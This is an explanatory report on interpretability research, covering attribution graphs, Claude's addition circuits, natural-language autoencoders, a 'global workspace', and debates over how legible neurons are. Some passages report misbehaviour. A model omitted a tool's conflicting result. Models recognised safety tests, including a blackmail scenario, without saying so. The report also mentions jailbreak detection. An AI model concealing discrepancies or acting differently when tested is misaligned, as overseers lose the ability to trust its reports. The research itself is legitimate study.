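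contribution = activity of the earlier feature × weight between the two

A feature with an activity of 4, connected to another feature by a weight of 0.5, contributes 2 to that feature's input. The total input to a feature is the sum of all such contributions, so researchers can draw a graph of what led to what. Even a short request can produce a graph with millions of connections. Researchers therefore remove the least influential parts, which typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. They then group similar features by hand.

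*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. When asked to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin". It could have memorised a similar sentence, or identified the state as Texas and then found its capital. The graph contained both a shortcut from Dallas to Austin and a path through features for Texas.

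To test this, the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original model and turned on features for California, which they had found with a sentence about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento". A graph describes the copy, so it is only a hypothesis about the original, and an experiment on the original is much better evidence.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answers 36 + 59 and found two main paths that run in parallel.

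One path estimates the size of the answer. It has features for adding something near 36 to something near 60, and these lead to a feature for sums near 92. The other path deals only with the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 lead to what the researchers call a lookup-table feature, which is active for exactly that combination, and from there to features for sums ending in 5. Of the numbers ending in 5, the nearest to 92 is 95, and features for 95 become active where the paths meet. (Ameisen and colleagues also describe a path of intermediate precision.)

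The lookup table is there for a mathematical reason. A feature adds up what each of the two numbers contributes and becomes active if the total is above a threshold, t. Suppose that a single feature could detect sums of 5 directly. Writing p for the contribution of the first number and q for that of the second, 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 would both have to activate it:

p(1) + q(4) > t

p(2) + q(3) > t

These four contributions add up to more than 2t. But the same four make up the totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, so at least one of those totals must also exceed t, and the feature would be active for a sum of 4 or 6. The model therefore needs an intermediate step, much as a network needs a second layer to compute exclusive-or.

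Ameisen and colleagues then suppressed the model's features for a last digit of 6. The path for the last digit collapsed, but the estimate of about 92 was mostly unaffected, and the model confidently answered 98. That answer is the right size, and its last digit could be explained by the model using the 9 twice, since 9 + 9 ends in 8. The same explanation predicts an answer of 92 when the features for 9 are suppressed instead, but the model answered 91. The researchers warn against reading too much into such numbers. The experiments confirm that there are two separate paths, but not every detail of how they combine.

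Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. Schools teach this method, but the graph for the same answer showed the two paths again. The researchers think the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to do addition separately, because training rewarded weights that gave right answers. So people can't find out how a model works just by asking it.

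Claude 3.5 Haiku has memorised the addition table for single digits, as many people have, and combines it with an estimate. It therefore seems neither to have stored whole sums nor to have learned to carry.

The same lookup feature is active in texts that contain no sums. One is a list of citations that includes volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's volumes count up from 1959, so the feature helps the model predict that volume 36 came out in 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. This counts against the idea that the network only stores data, because the model applies the same small piece of arithmetic where no sum is written.

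Addition is an unusually easy behaviour to study, because researchers can test a feature on all 10,000 pairs of numbers below 100. Ameisen and colleagues still mislabelled some features when they relied only on examples of text. For instance, they thought the feature for 6 + 9 represented sums ending in 5. They expect such mistakes to be worse for behaviours such as refusing a request, where nobody can list every case.

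### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the requests they tried. The published examples are successes, and even those capture only a small fraction of what the model does. Anthropic's summary of the research, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, says that the model's developers "don't understand how models do most of the things they do".

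The method's largest gap is attention. It fixes attention at its original values, so a graph shows what information moved from one token to another but not why. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude when the Second World War ended and gave it three options, with the correct year, 1945, as option B. According to the graph, Claude chose B because a feature for the correct option was active on B, but the graph does not show how Claude knew that 1945 was correct. In July 2025, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues introduced a way to explain attention in terms of features and add it to the graphs.

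The correction terms are also a problem, because they make the copy's output match the model's but nobody can interpret them. In one test, the researchers asked Claude for a program to steal passwords, scrambling the spelling and capitals of the request, and Claude refused. Almost everything in the graph for the scrambled words was correction terms, so the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from.

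The graphs also show only active features, although a feature can matter because something has switched it off. For example, Claude has "can't answer" features that are on by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. Explaining why Claude invents a fact about a person may require knowing why the "can't answer" features were inactive. The researchers found this mechanism by comparing a question about Michael Jordan with one about a made-up Michael Batkin.

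Features may also be narrower than the concepts people care about. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve sentences that Claude completes with the word "during" and found no feature that was active in all of them. Larger transcoders made features even narrower.

Finally, the copy may reach the same answer as the original in a different way. When the researchers made the same change to both, the effects were fairly similar one layer later, but the differences grew with each further layer. A graph is therefore more reliable about neighbouring steps than about a long chain of steps.

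### Activations described in words

In May 2026, Anthropic researchers published a method that explains a model's activations in ordinary sentences instead of lists of features. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) start with two copies of the model they want to study. They train one, the verbaliser, to turn an activation into a short text, and the other, the reconstructor, to turn that text back into an activation. The pair's score depends on how close the reconstructed activation is to the original, as Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* explains.

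The researchers measure success as the share of variance explained:

share explained = 1 − (average squared error ÷ average squared distance from the mean activation)

Always guessing the mean activation would score 0, and a perfect reconstruction would score 1. After training on summaries written by another Claude model, the pairs started at about 0.3 to 0.4 and ended at 0.6 to 0.8.

Two networks could raise this score by developing a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for this by paraphrasing the texts, reordering their points and translating them into French. The score fell only slightly, so the reconstructor seems to rely on what the words mean.

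Their most practical result came from an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English requests in Russian. In one such conversation, the texts mentioned Russian long before the reply began, even before the user mentioned vodka. When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. They suspected that someone had translated the questions in some training examples into English but left the answers in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples.

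In another case, the researchers combined two methods. They asked Opus 4.6 to use a tool for a calculation whose answer was 491, but rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The verbaliser's texts suggested that it had worked out 491 before it used the tool. A graph of features confirmed this, and showed that the model attended more strongly to its own earlier answer than to the tool's.

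Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also looked for signs that a model recognises a safety test without mentioning it. In a test where Claude can blackmail an engineer, Opus 4.6 declined and never mentioned a test in its written reasoning, but the verbaliser's text included the sentence "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

The researchers repeated the exercise on 16 sets of tests, checking 50 tokens from each reply. In ten sets, more than 5% of replies showed signs of awareness of being tested, and in seven of those the model never mentioned being tested. They also flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding conversations, both about designing tests. When they rewrote test questions to sound more realistic, the signs became rarer or stayed about as common. Nobody can check the percentages against what the model really represents, but they moved in the expected direction.

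The verbaliser often produces false statements. Given a text about Korean historical records, its output might include a source that the text never mentions. Its broad themes are more reliable than its details, and a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs over several tokens. These signs of reliability apply to claims about the input, which people can check by reading it. There is usually nothing to compare claims about the model's own processing with, and the verbaliser, being a language model, may add its own inferences.

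The researchers say that the method gives no insight into the algorithms a model implements. It can show that the model represented 491 before the tool returned a result, but not how the model calculated it. Marr's algorithmic level includes both representations and the steps that operate on them, and the method covers only the representations.

### A workspace that holds a tenth of the activity

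*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026) comes closer to explaining the steps. The term "global workspace" is from a theory in neuroscience that the brain makes a small selection of information available to many processes at once. The paper compares how brains and models use information, and takes no position on whether models have experiences.

The researchers wanted to find the parts of an activation that a model could put into words. They measured how a small change to the activations at one layer, hₗ, affects the activations at the last layer, for the current token and later ones, and averaged the result over a thousand texts:

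Jₗ = average of ∂h_final/∂hₗ

The model already has a weight matrix that turns final activations into a score for each token in its vocabulary. Applying that matrix to Jₗhₗ gives a list of words that the activations would tend to make the model output sooner or later. The averaging picks out words the model could output in many contexts, including words it isn't about to output.

For example, the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. "Spider" appeared on the list in the middle layers, although it was in neither the sentence nor the answer. When they swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. In 50 questions that needed an unstated step like this, a swap produced the matching answer 70% of the time. When they gave Claude Opus 4.5 the expression (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the top of the list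 was first 21, then 42, and finally 49.

These directions make up what the researchers call the workspace. About 25 of them are active at a time, in layers from roughly a third of the way through the model to shortly before the end. They account for at most 10% of the variance in the activations.

That small share has a large effect on some tasks. The researchers took the model's representation of an unstated step, such as China in a question about the country, and split it into a part inside the workspace and a part outside it. The part inside made up 10% to 15% of the variance. Swapping it changed the answer to the intended one in 61% of 90 questions, while swapping the part outside did so in 28%. When the researchers stopped the outside swap from affecting the workspace, its success rate fell to 6%.

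Other tasks hardly depend on the workspace. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the workspace. When they asked for a famous author who wrote in the language of the passage, the answer changed from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when they asked the model to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. To do this, it evidently used information about the passage's language from outside the workspace.

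The researchers also removed the ten most active workspace directions at each token. The model could still judge whether a text was positive or negative, and it answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before. Under the heaviest version of this treatment, its accuracy on questions with an unstated step fell to nearly zero, and it became worse at translation and sonnets than the smaller Haiku 4.5. Its performance on mathematics problems fell much less when it wrote out its working, presumably because it no longer had to hold the intermediate results internally.

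The 10% figure is a share of variance, which measures how much activations differ from one token to another, not how much they matter, so it doesn't mean that people understand a tenth of the model. Reading "spider" off a list also doesn't explain how the model gets from spider to 8. The method only covers concepts that fit in a single token, and the researchers think it captures the workspace only approximately. In a test that swapped one country, month, animal or number for another in different questions, the standard swap worked in 76 of 192 cases, and it worked least often for number words. The model may work with small numbers outside the workspace, or represent them inside it in a form the method can't read.

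### When simpler tools do better

An explanation of a model's features should help people do something they couldn't do before. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested sparse autoencoders on such a task in 2025, and the results were disappointing enough that the team gave this research a lower priority.

The researchers trained detectors to recognise when a user wants to do harm. Some harmful requests came with a "jailbreak", text meant to get round a model's safety training. Some harmless requests looked dangerous, such as one to count the words in a harmful question. The detectors were trained on about 4,000 examples and tested on 3,850 from other collections, which included jailbreaks absent from the training examples.

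They compared autoencoder features with a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a weight and adds the results, much as a single unit does. The probe was nearly perfect, even on unfamiliar examples. No single feature could do the task, even on the training examples. A combination of about 20 features could do it on the training examples, but did distinctly worse than the probe on unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoder further on chat conversations closed only about half of that gap.

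Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, objected that this was a poor test. Even a perfect list of a model's features might not help a detector work on unfamiliar examples, so failure on this task wouldn't show that the features were wrong. One of the DeepMind researchers replied that they had based their decision on several failed tasks and many known faults, and that such a large gap suggested the autoencoder had missed the right concept.

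Another of the team's experiments supports that reply. They trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstructions instead of the original activations, and it too did worse on unfamiliar examples. Whatever one thinks of the task, the reconstructions had evidently lost some of the information needed to detect harm.

The features did help the researchers find a mistake in their data. The harmful and harmless examples differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets, and a detector could have relied on that. But in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) got similar results with simpler tools when they looked for such misleading patterns.

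Nobody has a list of a real language model's true features to compare with the ones an autoencoder finds. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) therefore made artificial data from features they had chosen. The autoencoders recovered only 9% of those features.

These results count against the hope that sparse autoencoders would produce a complete inventory of a model's concepts. But a feature can be real and useful even if the list it comes from is incomplete, so the results don't undo findings that researchers have confirmed by intervening on a model, such as the villainous persona that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-4o.

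*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides the field's work into splitting a network into parts, describing what the parts do and testing the descriptions, and it identifies unsolved problems at every stage. Current ways of splitting networks leave errors, need a lot of computation for large models and assume that features combine by simple addition. Researchers also sometimes accept a plausible description before testing it properly.

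### More than one circuit for the same behaviour

Researchers can look for a circuit by removing parts of a network until only those needed for the right answers remain. They may find more than one such circuit. Combining the two exclusive-or networks described earlier gives a small example. Its first layer has four units: "or", "and", "the first input but not the second", and "the second but not the first". The output unit gives "and" a weight of −1 and the others a weight of 1, and has a bias of −0.5.

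| Inputs | Sum with all four units | Sum with only "or" and "and" | Sum with only the other two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 1, 0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0, 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1, 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The output is 1 whenever the sum is above zero, so all three versions are right every time. One researcher could remove the last two units and report that the network computes "or but not and". Another could remove the first two and report that it detects an input that is on by itself. Each would have experimental support. Someone who tried only one of these experiments might also wrongly conclude that the removed pair did nothing, because the answers stayed the same.

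Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) examined whether a network's behaviour has a unique explanation in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. They trained very small networks on logical functions and listed every candidate explanation, which is feasible only for networks of that size. They found that several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, that one circuit could have several interpretations, and that several algorithms could match the same network. They suggest that people who only want to predict and control a network may not need a unique explanation.

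This complicates kripken's argument that training settles on one procedure, which people then have to discover. The network in the example above runs both circuits, so it makes little sense to ask which one it really uses. Lindsey and colleagues also found parallel mechanisms in almost every request they studied. But the weights still rule out most explanations. Removing units from the example network could not leave a stored list of the four answers, and there could still be one right answer to how a chess network looks ahead.

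### Models that are easier to read

Researchers can train models that are easier to understand, instead of developing better tools for studying messy ones. In November 2025, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI published *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained small language models on computer code while forcing most of the weights to be zero, so that each unit had only a few connections. They then removed whatever a model didn't need for a particular task and examined what was left.

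In the programming language Python, quoted text must close with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. One of the models did this in a few steps that people can follow. One unit detected quotation marks of either kind, and another distinguished single from double. An attention head used the first signal to find the opening mark and copied the second signal to the end of the text, so the model produced the matching mark. The circuit still worked when the researchers removed the rest of the model, and the model failed at the task without the circuit.

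For a model of a given size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits easier to read but the model worse at predicting text. Larger models improve this trade-off, but the researchers had trouble keeping the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, a tiny fraction of the number in Kimi K3.

Engineers can therefore reduce opacity when they design a network, which gives some support to Guest and colleagues' emphasis on design. But Gao and colleagues only limited the number of connections. They still had to look inside the trained model to find out how it matched quotation marks.

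The table compares how far people can explain some of these behaviours.

| How far explained | Behaviour | What people can explain | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully, or nearly so | Matching quotation marks in a small weight-sparse model | Each step and the parts that carry it out | How the rest of that model works |
| Partly | Adding 36 and 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku | The two paths and the table of single digits | Exactly how the paths combine, and whatever the features miss |
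| Partly | Answering a question with an unstated step, such as the spider's legs | The intermediate concept, which researchers can swap to change the answer | How the model gets from the concept to the answer |
| Partly | Recognising a safety test without mentioning it | That the activations contain signs of it | How the model comes to recognise the test |
| Not at all | Recognising the scrambled request for a password-stealing program | Only that Claude refused | How the scrambled words led to the refusal |
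| Not at all | Everything a large language model does between a request and a full reply | Isolated steps | A procedure for the whole |

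## Whether what is still unexplained can be explained

Researchers disagree about whether anyone will ever fully describe the procedure that a large language model follows. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) is one of the most hopeful answers so far. He argues that people can understand most units in today's largest models by looking at them directly, and that the field gave up on this too early because it had misread a few examples from one image network.

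Cammarata was among the researchers who published those examples in 2020, and he came away from that period "pessimistic" about the field's future, according to *The Beauty of Something Grown*. Its writer, Dean Ball of OpenAI, said the new essay's release possibly marked "one of the most important single days in deep learning history". Many interpretability researchers were much less enthusiastic.

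### Why one unit seems to have several jobs

The most famous example of a polysemantic neuron is 4e:55, a unit in InceptionV1, a network that Google built in 2014 to recognise what is in a photograph. The unit responded strongly to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. A high output from this unit alone isn't enough for the next layer to distinguish a cat from a car.

The leading explanation for polysemanticity was superposition, in which unrelated features share units. People often confuse the two, but *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes polysemanticity, which people observe in a unit, from superposition, which is one possible reason for it.

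Two units are enough to store three features, for example cats, cars and dice. Each feature, when present, adds these amounts to the two activations:

| Feature | First unit | Second unit |
|---|---|---|
| Cats | 1 | 0 |
| Cars | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Dice | −0.5 | −0.87 |

To detect a feature, the next layer multiplies each activation by the feature's number for that unit and adds the results to get a reading. A photograph of a cat gives activations of 1 and 0, so the reading is 1 for cats and −0.5 for both cars and dice. If the nonlinearity turns negative readings into 0, the layer correctly detects only a cat.

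A photograph with both a cat and a car gives 0.5 and 0.87. The readings for cat and car are then each 0.5, half of what they should be. But if each of the three things appears in 1% of photographs, independently of the others, two or more appear together in only about 3 photographs out of 10,000. The network can therefore represent an extra feature with only rare and fairly mild errors.

More units leave room for far more features. If a model represents each token with m numbers, the squared overlap between two random directions averages 1/m. With 4,000 numbers, a typical overlap is about 0.016, where 1 would mean that the directions were the same. The model could therefore fit many more than 4,000 features, each disturbing the others only slightly.

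Sharing units makes the network harder for people to understand. Cats and dice share the first unit only because they rarely appear together, and poems would have worked as well as dice. So someone who knows what a unit responds to still knows hardly anything about why. Cammarata compares such a network to a knot that people have to untie before they can study anything. Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to untie it.

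### The cat, the car and the V

Cammarata had looked hundreds of times at the pictures that activate 4e:55. When he looked again and spent a few seconds wondering what single thing the unit might respond to, he decided it was a V shape. A cat's face narrows to a point, and so does the front of a car seen at an angle. The unit also responds to fox faces, flames, the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, while round shapes reduce its activation. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, it does not respond to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

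People had already considered whether the things that activate such a unit share a property. An older introduction to the subject, *what are polysemantic neurons*, suggests that a unit that responds to both cats and cars might detect sleekness. Other sleek things, such as snakes and ferrets, should then activate it too, but the introduction reports that researchers had run experiments like this and found only cats and cars. The test was sensible, but it can rule out only the properties that somebody thinks to test.

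Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the unit still detects cats and cars, and that the V is what they have in common. This is a weaker claim than many readers took from the essay. A plain V detector should respond to a folded napkin about as strongly as to a cat. A unit that detects cats, cars and some other pointed things is less tidy, but the shared V means the mixture is no longer arbitrary.

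The 2020 paper also described a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog units. Researchers thought the car feature was hidden among the dog units so that later units could recover it. Cammarata, who found the circuit with Chris Olah in 2019, now says that no later unit uses that combination of dog units, so nothing was hidden there. He never saw another circuit like it, and he knows of no other in print.

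His rival explanation is recursive generalisation. A unit comes to respond to one thing, then to related things, then to things related to those. His standard example is the unit that went from "iy" to "diy" to "do it yourself". Another example is a unit he found in a frontier language model, which mostly responded to "pr" but also to some Bengali and to web addresses containing strings of apparently random letters and digits. The Bengali translated to "pr", and the strings were "pr" words encoded in Base64, which represents data as plain text and in which "print" begins "cHJp".

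The two explanations lead to different predictions. If features share a unit only because they rarely occur together, retraining the network from different random weights should pair them differently, and copies saved during training should show unrelated responses appearing together. Under recursive generalisation, the copies should show one response developing from another. Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with its original design and followed the units he found hardest to interpret. He reports that their responses spread to plausibly related features.

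This method can mislead, because almost any two things have something in common, and a clever person who studies a set of pictures for long enough will find it. The remedy is to write the description down first and then use it to predict which new pictures will activate the unit. The bullet train and the pool table are encouraging for that reason, provided that somebody also looked for pointed things that do not activate the unit.

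### Three sets of figures

The essay's figures, and one that Hindustan Times reported alongside it, come from three networks.

| Network | Before | Now |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV1, last layer | Almost no units easy to interpret | 99–100% easy to interpret, after changes to the architecture |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.7% of 307,200 units | About 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning |
| Qwen3-32B | No earlier figure | About 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood |

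Cammarata blames InceptionV1's old architecture for the illegibility of its last layer. When he applied later engineering changes that help deep layers learn, keeping the network's size and training data the same, the last layer became legible. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. A small network had one unit for cars in general, and larger ones had separate units for many kinds of car, but he did not find that small networks combined unrelated things in one unit.

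This is good evidence that size alone doesn't make a network tangled, but it comes from a different network from the one that puzzled people in 2020. The original design still produces messy deep layers when Cammarata retrains it, so "already clean" fits the improved version better. As with OpenAI's weight-sparse models, a change in design made the learned part easier to read, though this time nobody intended it.

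The two GPT-2 XL figures are harder to compare. In 2023 OpenAI had GPT-4 write a short explanation for every unit and checked how well each explanation accounted for the unit's activity. The explanation captured more than half of the variance for only 5,203 units, which is the 1.7%. The new figure counts units with one main meaning, and a unit can easily have one main meaning but fail the older test.

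Cammarata mentions a unit for the *Titanic* that also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Suppose, with invented numbers, that its activation is 10 on 100 tokens about the ship, 1 on 20,000 tokens about voyages and engines, and 0 on the rest of a million tokens. An explanation that covers only the *Titanic* then accounts for about 34% of the variance, because there are so many weak responses. By the 2023 measure the unit counts as unexplained, although someone who looked at its 100 strongest activations would confidently call it the *Titanic* unit.

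Sampling error is a smaller problem than deciding what counts as one meaning. With 500 units chosen at random, 70% is probably within about 4 percentage points of the true share, but nobody knows how much the figure would change if someone else made that decision.

The figure for Qwen3-32B also differs because it counts poles. In many recent language models, a unit computes two weighted sums, passes one through a nonlinearity and multiplies the results, so its activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative. Each sign is a pole. A unit that responded to tax law on its positive side and to football on its negative side would have two unrelated jobs, but it would be counted as two poles with one job each. Even leaving that aside, if 90% of poles have one job and a unit's two poles are independent, only 81% of units have one job on each side.

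So nobody went from understanding 1.7% of a model to understanding 90% of one. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) makes this point, and calls the essay "solid" but overstated in some ways. In a footnote, Cammarata calls the Qwen audit preliminary and says the share depends on how far into the weak activations one looks and on what one counts as a single thing. He says he put the number back only because early reviewers felt lost without it.

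Thresholds have long been a difficulty. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) lists three reasons why researchers stopped reading units directly: a unit can mix several meanings, nobody stated a threshold for including a unit on a list, and readings from one study didn't carry over to the next. Recursive generalisation addresses only the first. The paper tries to address the other two by having researchers declare in advance which inputs they are sampling and which unit of measurement they are using for the response.

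### What the critics said

According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks the essay is too loose about what counts as a unit with a single meaning, and several of its examples still look to him like units with more than one.

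Two others criticised the essay more harshly in an MIT Technology Review article, which *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises. Chris Potts of Stanford University said that the essay is little more than a hunch and makes none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, whose group got stuck on the network with 432 weights, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture.

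Cammarata told the magazine that some people had taken his claims too far. He said that the good news has limits and that it is still an open question how much combinations of units matter. In the essay, he partly answers the charge of looseness by saying he would rather describe a unit that responds to two or three things as one unit with a few grouped meanings, since the network evidently treats those things as similar. That may be right about the network, but it makes the claim that most units have one main job harder to disprove.

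Cammarata's employer, Goodfire, stands to gain if networks can be understood. Investors valued it at $1.25 billion in February 2026. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI has held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or a partnership, and that chief executive Sam Altman took a particular interest in Cammarata's work during them. Some of the warmest public praise for the work came from OpenAI staff. None of this counts against the findings, but it makes checks by outsiders more valuable than usual.

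### A label is less than an explanation

Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% could both be roughly right, although they seem to be conflicting estimates of the same quantity. A person can know what every unit responds to without knowing how the network uses those responses.

A small network that drives a car might have one unit that is active in the dark, another that is active on wet roads, and a third that takes input from both and slows the car down. Depending on its bias, the third unit slows the car when it is either dark or wet, or only when it is both. The three units would have the same labels in either case, so the labels aren't enough to tell when the car will slow down.

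With three units, anyone can settle this by reading the bias. A unit in a language model typically takes thousands of inputs, many of them from units that have thousands of inputs of their own. Even if every one of GPT-2 XL's 307,200 units were labelled, there would still be about 47 billion pairs that might do something together. Most of those pairs surely don't matter, but Nanda is worried about guarantees. A complete set of labels wouldn't rule out his example, in which a unit for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a unit for socks.

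Cammarata answers that, as in a crossword, each unit people identify limits what its neighbours could be doing, so mapping the whole network might be easier than explaining only the parts people care about. He suggests that this might be most of what the field needs, but marks that idea as highly speculative. In the modular-addition network, identifying the waves did make the rest much easier to work out, but ARC's rough account of five units did little to help explain the other eleven.

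### The companion paper and its first checks

On 10 November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) published *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical paper promised in the essay. Cammarata is a co-author. They conclude that units are "sparse, concisely describable, and predictable", and they grade written descriptions in several ways, including by simulating a unit's activity from its description. One unit, for Colorado, has a rare second mode for tornadoes, which shows how much can depend on who decides what counts as a second function.

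Sparse here means only a few units matter at a time. The researchers kept the most strongly activated units in each layer, set the rest to zero and measured how much worse the model predicted text. In one mixture-of-experts Qwen model, they kept 320 of the 4,096 units in the experts chosen for each token, and the prediction error (loss) rose by 2.9%.

Eighteen days later, inneratom-ai (2026), a small research group, repeated the test on 23 models in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*. It measured how many units each model had to keep to hold the rise in loss to the same 2.9%. Within Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of units needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. The largest model was cleaner only in proportion to its size. It has 36 times as many units as the smallest, and the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

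The other three families without experts showed the same pattern, though in IBM's Granite the number rose by only 40%. At one second per unit, examining those 286,000 units would take more than three days for a single token of the largest Gemma model. inneratom-ai also found that the share in Goodfire's own test model rises from 7.8% to about 18% when the units of the expert that always runs are included. A study of the claim that 90% of poles have one job is still to come.

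Some explanations may need far fewer than 286,000 units. The test measures what a model needs in order to predict all kinds of text almost as well as before, whereas a researcher usually wants to explain one behaviour. For that narrower purpose, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, by Arora, Wu and colleagues, found that ordinary units give circuits as sparse as those from autoencoder features. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports that many of the features in a transcoder closely match single units of the original model, so some researchers may have been training a second network to find things already present in the first. For those features, the unit's activity alone predicts whether the feature is active with a median score of at least 0.977, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

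*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), written in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, examines what a unit adds to the model's output, whereas most earlier studies had looked only at what activates it. It describes a unit in a Llama model that is active in a question about password-cracking software and in one about the author of a Gospel. Judged by its inputs, the unit is highly polysemantic. But in both cases it pushes the model towards the word "John", since the software is called John the Ripper and the Gospel's author is John the evangelist.

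In the cases they sampled, a unit contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many units, most of which stand for concepts related to the fact. This supports Cammarata's view that single units are legible, but also shows that even a simple fact usually depends on many of them.

However, *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compares the units of AlexNet, an older image network, with its principal components, the combinations of units along which the activations vary most. The most important components gave more complete explanations than the most important units, and people in a user study found the components easier to interpret.

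Superposition itself also persists in large language models. Yizhou Liu, Ziming Liu and Jeff Gore of MIT examined models with up to roughly 70 billion weights and found that the lists of numbers for different tokens overlap by the amount expected if the model were fitting them all into too small a space. The Decoder's *MIT study explains why scaling language models works so reliably* describes how this accounts for part of the scaling laws. The error from the overlaps falls roughly as 1/m, where m is the length of each list. The measured exponent was 0.91, so doubling m leaves about 53% of that error.

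Cammarata's argument is mostly about the units inside each layer, while the MIT study is about the space layers use to pass information to one another. A model could have neat units and still pack its tokens tightly into that space. If it does, rejecting superposition as an explanation for 4e:55 still leaves the problem of reading what passes between layers.

### Limits that more research might not remove

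Even if all of Cammarata's figures hold up, some people expect a large part of these networks to stay unexplained permanently. Olah has said that a large fraction of the neural network universe may be "effectively unobservable dark matter". Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, went further in a talk in October 2024. He doubted, for fundamental reasons, that people would ever interpret what happens inside neural networks, although they might find some interesting clues. He hoped instead to make the process by which an AI reaches its answers divisible into parts that people can interpret. Xataka's *El miedo a la IA nace de nuestra incapacidad para entender* gives his words in Spanish.

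In a 2009 article on computer simulations, the philosopher Paul Humphreys defined this kind of limit. A process is epistemically opaque to someone at a given time if they don't know all the elements of it that matter for knowledge about it. It is essentially opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible for them ever to know all those elements. More research can end epistemic opacity unless it is essential. Essential opacity resembles McGinn's cognitive closure, except that it applies to a particular process.

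A language model is essentially opaque if every multiplication counts as a relevant element. At one multiplication per second, a person would need about 3,300 years to check what Kimi K3 does for a single token.

But this argument would also make Deep Blue unexplainable. It examined around 200 million chess positions a second, so following one second of its play at one position per second would take more than six years. Its engineers still understood it, because the relevant elements were the rules for searching and scoring, which fit in a manageable number of pages. Applying Humphreys's definition to a trained network therefore depends on whether the network has a description at that level. The modular-addition network has one, but Gyges suspects that some networks don't, and the definition can't be used to determine which case is typical.

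Whether a network can be explained also depends on who is trying to understand it. Humphreys defines opacity relative to an agent, and a single person with a pencil is a different agent from a research community with computers and automated assistants that test explanations around the clock. Cammarata's hopes rest largely on experiments at that scale. But even if the assistants came to understand a network, it would remain essentially opaque to us if people couldn't follow their account.

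Mario Krenn, a physicist who uses computers to design experiments, has similarly worried that machines will find solutions that work but that physicists cannot follow. In 2016 Krenn and colleagues described Melvin, a program that combines lasers, crystals, mirrors and other parts, calculates the quantum state each arrangement would produce, and keeps the useful ones. They wrote that many of its designs used unfamiliar techniques that were hard to understand intuitively. Melvin wasn't a neural network, and its developers could easily read its code and designs, but they couldn't always see why a design worked.

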